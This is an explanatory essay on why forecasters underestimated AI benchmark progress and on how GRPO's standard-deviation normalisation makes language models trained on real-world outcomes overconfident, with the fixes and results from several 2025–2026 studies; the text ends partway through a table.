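In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked them about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters with strong records on political questions, and others were experts in the fields concerned. Several questions asked how AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. When 38 of the 172 questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, compared those answers with the forecasts. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to four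 AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams from school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain these misses. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

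### Who missed, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to repeatedly survey experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel that August. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

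| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

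Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, so the typical forecaster missed by more. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the stated range or was on course to. The other two forecasts were much too low.

Forecasters also expected much slower progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve one of the most famous open problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. That does not contradict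 a 60% forecast, but a 60% chance over 15 years is only about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year.

Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, makes their record look much worse, marking only one of its five settled predictions correct. But it covers the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be typical, and it counts any missed deadline as a failure, so a leader who predicts six months for something that takes twelve is always marked wrong.

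One group predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025 about the coming year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Months after the survey, Todd forecast a lower score for a date a year later. The survey respondents were also close on a test of machine learning research, but 7 points too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

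It was possible, then, to foresee the benchmark results. But most of these respondents had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. People who expect rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid, and one year of accurate forecasts is not enough to tell whether they would have noticed a slowdown.

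### Revising the level but not the rate

A forecaster whose last forecast was too low can revise the level, by starting from the new and higher result. They can also revise the rate, by assuming that results will improve faster from now on. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length quadruples every year. A forecaster who thinks it doubles every year makes a new forecast each January for the end of that year:

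| Year | Actual length | Forecast after revising only the level | Forecast after revising the level and the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| 3 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 54 hours |
| 4 | 256 hours | 128 hours | 235 hours |

In the last column, the forecaster moves their growth factor halfway towards 4 after each result (by ratio, not by difference), from 2 to 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7. Their forecast rises from half the actual length to 92% of it. The forecaster who revises only the level also responds to the feedback. After the first year, they double their forecast for the second, from 4 hours to 8. They may feel that they have learned from each miss, but every new forecast is still half the actual length.

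Thinking in percentage points instead of ratios causes a similar error, which Todd admits to making. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 10% in a year, adding another eight points gives a forecast of 18% for the following year. But if the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor again, the score will be 38%.

The revenue forecasts that Epoch AI examined underestimated both the starting level and the growth rate. The median forecaster expected three AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. The forecast also implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8, so the forecast growth was too low by a factor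 of 1.4. Correcting the starting figure would have removed only about half of the error.

### Second attempts

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that awards prize money to accurate forecasters. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark and 57.1% on MMLU for 30 June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both of which the forecasters had considered very unlikely.

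In July 2022, when the MMLU record was about 68%, the platform's forecasters next gave a median forecast of 72.5% for June 2023. They had accepted the new level but expected it to rise by less than five points. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the methods of two existing models would probably already give 74.2%. The result was 86.4%, according to a reader's comment on Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, which was again far outside the forecasters' range. They did better on MATH, where the score of 69.6% fell within their range. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) also scored his own forecasts, which he had made after underestimating progress the year before. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Both forecasts were good, but two results are little evidence.

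The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made their first forecasts around the time of the MATH surprise. They put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% by 2024, and raised their forecast after hearing the news. At least one participant cited the earlier miss as a warning not to underestimate progress. Yet by August 2023, forecasts on the website Metaculus put a 25% chance on the 2024 MATH score exceeding the superforecasters' revised 95th percentile, and a 50% chance on the same for MMLU. If the superforecasters' ranges had been right, both chances would have been about 5%.

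The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most people changed their rating by less than a point. It is too early to tell whether these changes were large enough, because the forecasts are for 2040.

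A second question in the 2026 survey is more informative about rates of progress. It concerned the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% chance of success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, METR reported a model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

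METR's 50% time horizons doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If the 80% horizon had grown at that pace from April, it would have reached about eight hours by the end of 2026. The median expert forecasts were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, which implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years from 2027 on. These medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one expert's view, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But the forecasts started from the latest level and assumed much slower growth than the latest rate.

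Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised both the starting level and the growth rate in a forecast. On 14 January 2026, when the 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every five months. A month later, a new model reached about 12 hours. Growth at the old rate from that new level would have given about 47 hours by December. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra (2026) instead guessed more than 100 hours, which implies a doubling at least every 3.3 months.

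### One surprise or many

The four results in the 2022 tournament may well share a cause, since a better language model tends to do better at mathematics, exams and reading all at once. Epoch AI found the benchmarks in its survey to be quite correlated, and suggests that they may all measure one underlying capability. A shared cause would make the four results weaker evidence against the superforecasters. If the results were independent, the chance of all four by the superforecasters' forecasts was 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. If whatever produced the Olympiad medal also guaranteed the other three, the chance was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

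Correlation limits how much extra questions can help. If each of n forecast errors has the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones and forty are worth 1.95. No number of questions is ever worth more than two.

Repeated underestimates are weaker evidence of bias when they share a cause. Suppose unbiased forecasters see half of all results land above their median, while biased ones see 80% do so. Ten results above the median then favour bias by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1, if they are independent, but by only 1.6 to 1 if they all reflect one surprise.

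Forecasts made at the same time for different years don't solve the problem. If a breakthrough arrives in the first year, the forecasts already made for the second, third and fourth years will all turn out too low, even if progress then returns to its expected rate. Although blaming timing resembles the excuse of being nearly right, timing did decide the direction of one of the largest misses on record. The 50.3% MATH score came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecast of 12.7% too high.

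To tell a bias from one unlucky draw, an analyst needs new forecasts for each period, made after everyone has seen the last results, on questions chosen before anyone knows which will be surprising. The analyst would note the percentile at which each result fell, average the percentiles within each period, and count periods instead of questions. Later periods should average around the 50th percentile if the surprise was a one-off, and repeatedly above it if forecasters keep assuming too low a rate. If biased forecasters see high results in 80% of periods, it takes about 16 periods on average for the evidence to favour bias by 20 to 1. That is 16 years of yearly forecasts, though quarterly ones could take four if each quarter brought its own surprises. Taking the size of each miss into account would shorten the wait, because a result that forecasters thought nearly impossible is stronger evidence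 than one just above their median.

The existing record falls well short of this, but it contains more than one surprise. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU in 2022 and again, with fresh forecasts, in 2023. Most of the institute's panel underestimated progress on different benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. These are different groups, and Todd chose to write about the period because it was surprising. Still, a tendency to assume too slow a rate of progress on benchmarks explains the repeated misses better than a single shock in 2022 does.

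Any such bias seems to be narrow. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned in 2019 and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue but overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

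### Overcorrecting

After one low forecast, nobody can tell whether the result was a one-off jump or a sign of faster growth. In the earlier example, the forecaster expected 2 hours and saw 4. The next result will be 16 hours if growth is now fourfold, or 8 hours if the jump was a one-off and growth returns to twofold. A forecaster who assumes the wrong rate will be off by a factor of two. A forecast of about 11 hours, the geometric midpoint, will be off by a factor of 1.4 in either case. Todd's early forecasts often fell between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. They were too low because the faster trend continued, but that does not make the compromise unreasonable when Todd made it.

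Forecasters who revise their expected rate of progress after every surprise risk reacting to noise. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. The organisation's 2026 post moved back towards faster progress after several models beat expectations. It treats one such model as weak evidence, since some models will be larger jumps than others, and gives more weight to the next model also beating expectations. Cotra's revision relied on a noisier measurement, METR's estimate of 12 hours, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the five hours Cotra had started from. Cotra also had other evidence, including that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the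 time.

Overestimates of AI progress can last as long as underestimates. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s many speech researchers, himself included, thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. Bill Gates predicted at various times that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. With each new date, he accounted for the technology not having arrived yet, but still assumed it was progressing fast enough to arrive soon.

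## A training algorithm that turns random outcomes into overconfidence

People who forecast AI progress have few independent results to learn from. Engineers who train an AI model to forecast can give it thousands, and self-serving memory doesn't distort them. Yet Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that one widely used training method taught models to give a 99% chance to events that were only somewhat more likely than not. A single division in the training algorithm caused this overconfidence, even though the outcomes were accurate and complete and the scoring rule was proper.

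### How a language model learns from outcomes

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it calculates. If someone asks it the same forecasting question several times, it will therefore give different answers, such as 70%, 90% and 75%. Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses this variation by having the model produce a group of forecasts for each training question, usually with written reasoning before each one. A program scores every forecast against what happened. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's policy, meaning its current probabilities of giving each possible answer, so that forecasts with good scores become more likely and those with poor scores less likely.

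The algorithm compares each forecast's score with a baseline, which is an estimate of the model's average score on that question. A log score of −0.4, for example, is good only if the model usually scores lower on the question. The forecast's advantage is its score minus the baseline. Training makes forecasts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the score is further from the baseline.

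Bereket and Leskovec compared three popular algorithms, which estimate the advantage in different ways:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the score, and uses the prediction as the baseline.
- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other forecasts in the group.
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average score of the whole group, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

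Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train models in mathematics. It became popular partly because it needs no second model, which saves about 40% of the memory (Levy, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*). The division keeps changes to the model similar in size whether a group's scores are far apart or close together, which makes training more stable.

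### Simulated questions and real genes

Bereket and Leskovec first used simulated data so that they would know the true probabilities. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random rate of "yes" answers between 0% and 100%, and drew the answers at those rates. Their "model" was a table listing the probability of giving each forecast from 1% to 99% in each category. The reward was the log score. Each category had about 500 questions, far more than the 84 results needed to detect a ten-point bias in the earlier example.

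GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a rate above 50%, and 1% for every category with a rate below 50%. PPO, RLOO and a version of GRPO without the division came very close to the true rates.

In their second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a laboratory study in which biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model had to estimate the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in the cell. The effect was strong in half of the cases in the data. The researchers tested the trained models on genes that were not in the training data.

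They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins, finding the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps. A calibration error of 0.239 means that forecasts differed from observed frequencies by about 24 percentage points on average. To measure accuracy, they counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes".

| | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
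|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Judged by accuracy alone, all four methods worked equally well. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so changing 60% to 99% makes no difference. Some of the damage did show up in a measure of how well forecasts rank events by likelihood. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case, counting ties as half. In the simulation it was 75% for GRPO and 82% for the others. GRPO scored lower because a model that forecasts 99% for every likely event does not distinguish a 55% event from a 95% one.

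GRPO was used to maximise the log score, but it produced a model that scored worse than random guessing. When rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the likelier answer comes up 75% of the time on average, so a model that always gives that answer 99% has an expected score of about −1.16. Picking a forecast at random from 1% to 99% would score −0.98, saying 50% every time would score −0.69, and reporting the true rates would score −0.50.

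In the gene experiment, GRPO's score on a separate set of validation questions began to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec continued training to see where it would end up. Engineers watching that score would have stopped sooner, so the error of 0.292 is probably larger than a careful team would get.

### Why the division favours the bolder forecast

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model produces two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The table shows how GRPO would judge the 90% forecast with and without the division:

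| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of the 70% forecast | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Log score of the 90% forecast | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of 90%, without the division | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
| Standard deviation of the two scores | 0.126 | 0.549 | |
| Advantage of 90%, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the 90% forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses more than four times as much when it doesn't. Its expected advantage is

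0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.077,

so the model learns to say 90% less often. With two forecasts, the standard deviation is always half the difference between their scores, which is also the size of each forecast's advantage. Dividing one by the other therefore always gives +1 or −1. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. The expected advantage of saying 90% becomes

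0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4,

and the model learns to say 90% more often.

The bolder forecast wins seven times in ten, as in the earlier Brier score example. Only the size of its losses counts against it, and the division removes information about that size.

With two forecasts, the higher one gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the higher forecast's expected advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 50%. So a forecast of 99% beats every lower forecast on average, even if the true chance is 51%. The log score, the Brier score and even the improper absolute difference all give the same +1 and −1, because they rank the two forecasts in the same order.

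### A target that keeps moving

Real training uses larger groups, typically of four to 16 forecasts, where the sizes of the scores still matter to some extent. Bereket and Leskovec derived a general expression for this case. Let r(f, 1) be the score of forecast f if the event happens and r(f, 0) its score if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the model's average scores under those two outcomes. The true advantage of f is

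A(f) = p[r(f, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)[r(f, 0) − μ₀].

With the division, the expected advantage is approximately

p[r(f, 1) − μ₁]/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)[r(f, 0) − μ₀]/(σ₀ + ε),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of a group's scores under each outcome, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The approximation assumes a large group.

If σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, the division does no harm, because it scales both terms equally. If they differ, it has the same effect as changing the event's probability, because the outcome with the more widely spread scores gets less weight. Suppose the event's true probability is 70% and a large group is evenly split between forecasts of 70% and 90%. As in the table, σ₀ is then 4.4 times σ₁, so the true odds of 7 to 3 become about 10 to 1, and the model learns as if the event had a 91% chance.

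The size of this error depends on the policy. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for an event with a 70% chance under three policies. When the model's forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, GRPO's estimates were nearly correct, because σ₁ and σ₀ were about the same. When the forecasts clustered around the correct 70%, GRPO overestimated the advantages of higher forecasts, and it did so even more when the forecasts clustered near 99%. The error therefore appears only once the model has started to learn, and it grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

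A short calculation shows why the process doesn't stop. Suppose the forecasts cluster closely around some value c. Raising a forecast slightly improves the log score at a rate of 1/c if the event happens, and worsens it at a rate of 1/(1 − c) if it doesn't. The ratio of σ₀ to σ₁ is therefore c/(1 − c). The division multiplies the true odds by this ratio, so the model moves towards a target t given by

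t/(1 − t) = p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c).

In words, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. For an event with a 70% chance:

| Where the forecasts cluster | Where training pushes them |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 98% |

When a model reaches the right answer, training pushes it past that answer, and the target stays ahead of the forecasts until they hit the highest value allowed. This is amplification, as in the airline's booking system. The target would match the current forecast only for an event with a true chance of exactly 50%. This fits the simulation, where every category above 50% ended at 99%.

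Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern with the Brier score and suspected it would occur with any strictly proper score, but left the proof to others. The calculation above supports this, at least for smooth scores and closely clustered forecasts. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes the probability is c can't expect to gain by reporting slightly more, so the gain if the event happens, weighted by c, must equal the loss if it doesn't, weighted by 1 − c. The ratio of σ₀ to σ₁ is therefore c/(1 − c) for every such score.

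This problem wouldn't have shown up in mathematics, the subject for which DeepSeek's researchers developed GRPO. An arithmetic problem has the same correct answer every time, so there is only one outcome and one standard deviation to divide by. Dividing by it changes how much each problem counts, but not which answer scores highest.

### Removing the division

The fix is to keep subtracting the group's average reward but stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. For a group of G forecasts, each forecast's expected advantage is then (G − 1)/G times its true advantage. With four forecasts, every advantage shrinks to three quarters of its true value, so each training step is smaller but its direction doesn't change.

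Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already made this change in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a model on questions from the betting site Polymarket. They argued that the division hid the rare, large penalties from which a model learns calibration. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme. These shares don't show which model was better calibrated, since extreme forecasts are sometimes warranted, but a forecast of exactly 0% is a mistake for an event that is only unlikely.

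Removing the division also made some of the model's answers switch between English and Chinese or lapse into gibberish. When Turtel and colleagues trained on a larger set of questions, they added penalties for such text, which made the problem less common.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, provide the best test on real events. They trained a language model called GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once using the Brier score as the reward and once using the log score. They then tested it on 797 forecasting tasks, most of which had several possible answers. These are the Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

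| Reward used in training | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The model scored 0.731 before training, so training with the division made it worse. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. As in the gene experiment, the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer was right didn't change significantly.

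About half of the gap in the top row comes instead from unusable answers, each of which received the worst possible score. The model trained with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188 answers, while the other gave only three. In the log-score comparison, both models gave very few unusable answers, and the gap is just as large.

Ye and colleagues also extended the theory to questions with more than two answers. The division still gives less weight to outcomes whose scores vary more, but this does not always cause overconfidence. It can instead flatten the probabilities or move them from one answer to another. In their experiments, it made the forecasts too extreme.

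Several forecasting teams now leave out the division, but others who train models on probabilities keep it. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 article by the forecasting company Mantic, specifies "no division by the standard deviation". *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method only as GRPO with a Brier reward. Its models' calibration improved over eight days of training, so either the team had dropped the division or eight days was too short for its effect to outweigh what the models were learning.

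Levy gives the standard formula, which includes the division, but mostly avoided the problem by rewarding forecasts for matching Polymarket's prices, which are fixed targets, instead of the outcomes. Levy chose prices because single outcomes are so noisy. In one test, Levy took math problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and trained a model on simulated coin flips with those chances. The model did nearly as well in one run as a model trained on the exact answers, but in another it was closer to a model that had received no useful feedback. Levy attributed the difference to luck in the coin flips. But if these runs included the division, the division would also have pushed forecasts to extremes, so the test may make outcomes look less useful than they are.

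The division is also common when training a model to answer a question and state its confidence. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers typically use GRPO for this, even when the reward includes a Brier score. The distortion should usually be weaker here because each attempt has its own answer, so a group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the algorithm applies the same divisor to all of them. But if nearly all the attempts give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, and the original problem returns.

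### Other sources of overconfidence

Removing the division doesn't guarantee a calibrated model, because GRPO can also produce overconfidence in mathematics, where outcomes aren't random. Studies of this effect usually base the reward only on whether the answer is right, and they often measure confidence as the probability the model gives to its own text rather than as a forecast it states.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, found that training pushed a small model's confidence close to 100% for right and wrong answers alike. They attribute this to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one round of training can change the probability of any piece of text. They argue that clipping lets increases in probability build up but cuts off decreases. Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, including a very strict limit, and found that it didn't affect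 the calibration of stated forecasts. Clipping may still matter for the kind of confidence that Zhou and colleagues measured, but there is little reason to think it explains overconfident forecasts. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead attributes overconfidence to the way GRPO and similar methods calculate advantages from differences in reward within a group.

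A more basic problem is that a reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to express doubt. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on problems from a 2024 American competition. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Overconfidence rose less than confidence, probably because the model was also solving more problems.

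Ma and colleagues argue that this reward leads a model to put all its probability on a single answer. The reward allows this but doesn't require it, because a model that divided its probability among several correct solutions would earn just as much. Ma and colleagues also proved that if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, a training step that improves accuracy works against calibration. This helps explain why adding a calibration term to the reward improved calibration in their tests but lowered accuracy.

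Their solution is to reward the answer and the stated confidence separately. The reward for confidence depends partly on how many of the model's attempts at the same problem were correct (12 out of 16, for example), which is less noisy than the result of a single attempt. Across five sets of mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO. Forecasters of real events can't reduce noise this way, because 16 forecasts of an election all depend on the same result.

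## Language models trained on resolved real-world events

A single election provides only one result, but a model can train on the results of thousands of different events. Several groups trained models this way in 2025 and 2026, and most of the models became better calibrated. This is good evidence that outcomes can correct a forecasting bias, although there may be some biases they can't correct.

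### Practising on the recent past

Waiting for new events to resolve would take months, so trainers use events that have already happened and hide the later news from the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick a date and collect news articles published up to then.
2. Use those articles to write a yes-or-no question about something due to be settled later.
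3. Give the model only the earlier articles and have it make four forecasts.
4. Have a separate language model, which never sees the forecasts, read later news and decide what happened. Discard the question if the answer is unclear.
5. Score each forecast, subtract the average score of the four, and adjust the model.

The events must also come after the model's knowledge cutoff, the latest date covered by its original training text. Otherwise, that text might already contain the outcomes.

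Three other systems vary this procedure. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster on questions whose answer is a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the model search for its own evidence during training. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues also had the model search for its own evidence during training, and had it forecast each event on several dates.

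| | Training questions | Model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 written from news | Qwen3-32B | Log score |
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 written from news | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy and Brier score |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Brier score |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 from Polymarket, on 3,965 question-dates | GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score |

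### How much the models improved

Before training, the *Future-as-Label* model had a Brier score of 0.247 on 293 questions from Metaculus, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. After training it scored 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 22 percentage points to 10. Turtel and colleagues also ran the untrained model seven times on each question and took the median forecast, which scored 0.239 with a calibration error of 23 points. Averaging removes only noise, so this suggests that training corrected a bias.

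This group works at Lightning Rod Labs, which markets a platform for generating training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But it has released the model and the dataset, so others can check the work. Chandak and colleagues are academics, Ye and colleagues work at Georgia Tech and Amazon, and Afifi and colleagues work at Future Principle.

AlphaBet's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. To find out why, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had each found, then had both models forecast from the same articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better, whereas using the articles it had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. With no articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for giving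 every answer the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765, which suggests that training had mainly reduced unfounded confidence.

Forecasting each event on several dates also helped. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668. The extra forecasts show the model how much weight early evidence deserves, although they add no independent outcomes. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Even so, AlphaBet's average log score was 0.40 below that of Polymarket's prices.

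Afifi and colleagues trained a model and reduced its calibration error from 18.5 points to 12.8, though the comparison is a little uneven because the untrained model answered only 79% of the questions and the trained model answered nearly all of them. The trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than always saying 50%, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The models could not see those prices, and the questions were fairly hard because the researchers had excluded any that the market put below 10% or above 90%.

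Chandak and colleagues report that their small model matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration on questions from May to August 2025. When Ye and colleagues applied the same method to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of questions but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another, though chance could explain either change. They suggest that the method made the model worse at research because it had trained on articles chosen for it. After training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4.

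Outcome training can also leave much of a model's overconfidence uncorrected. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that the company Eternis had trained on the questions by Chandak and colleagues. Its average confidence was about 50%, but it was right only 37% of the time. When its stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Its developers may have rewarded it only for correct answers, which would help explain the overconfidence.

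### Giving a model a reason to report doubt

Suppose a model must predict the winner of an election and state its confidence, and the favourite has a 60% chance of winning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, naming the favourite earns 0.6 on average whether the model says it is 60% or 100% sure, so the reward gives it no incentive to report the accurate figure.

This reward also discourages variety. A model that named the favourite six times in ten and the rival four times in ten would earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, less than the 0.6 it would earn by always naming the favourite, so training pushes it to do that. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* how models trained this way repeat one dominant answer even when others are plausible. They trained models to list three diagnoses for a patient, each with a probability.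 The lists covered more of the correct diagnoses, but the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give only one.

A simpler remedy, proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

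The second term is zero when the model reports its true chance of being right, and the first is largest for the likeliest answer.

| Answer and stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
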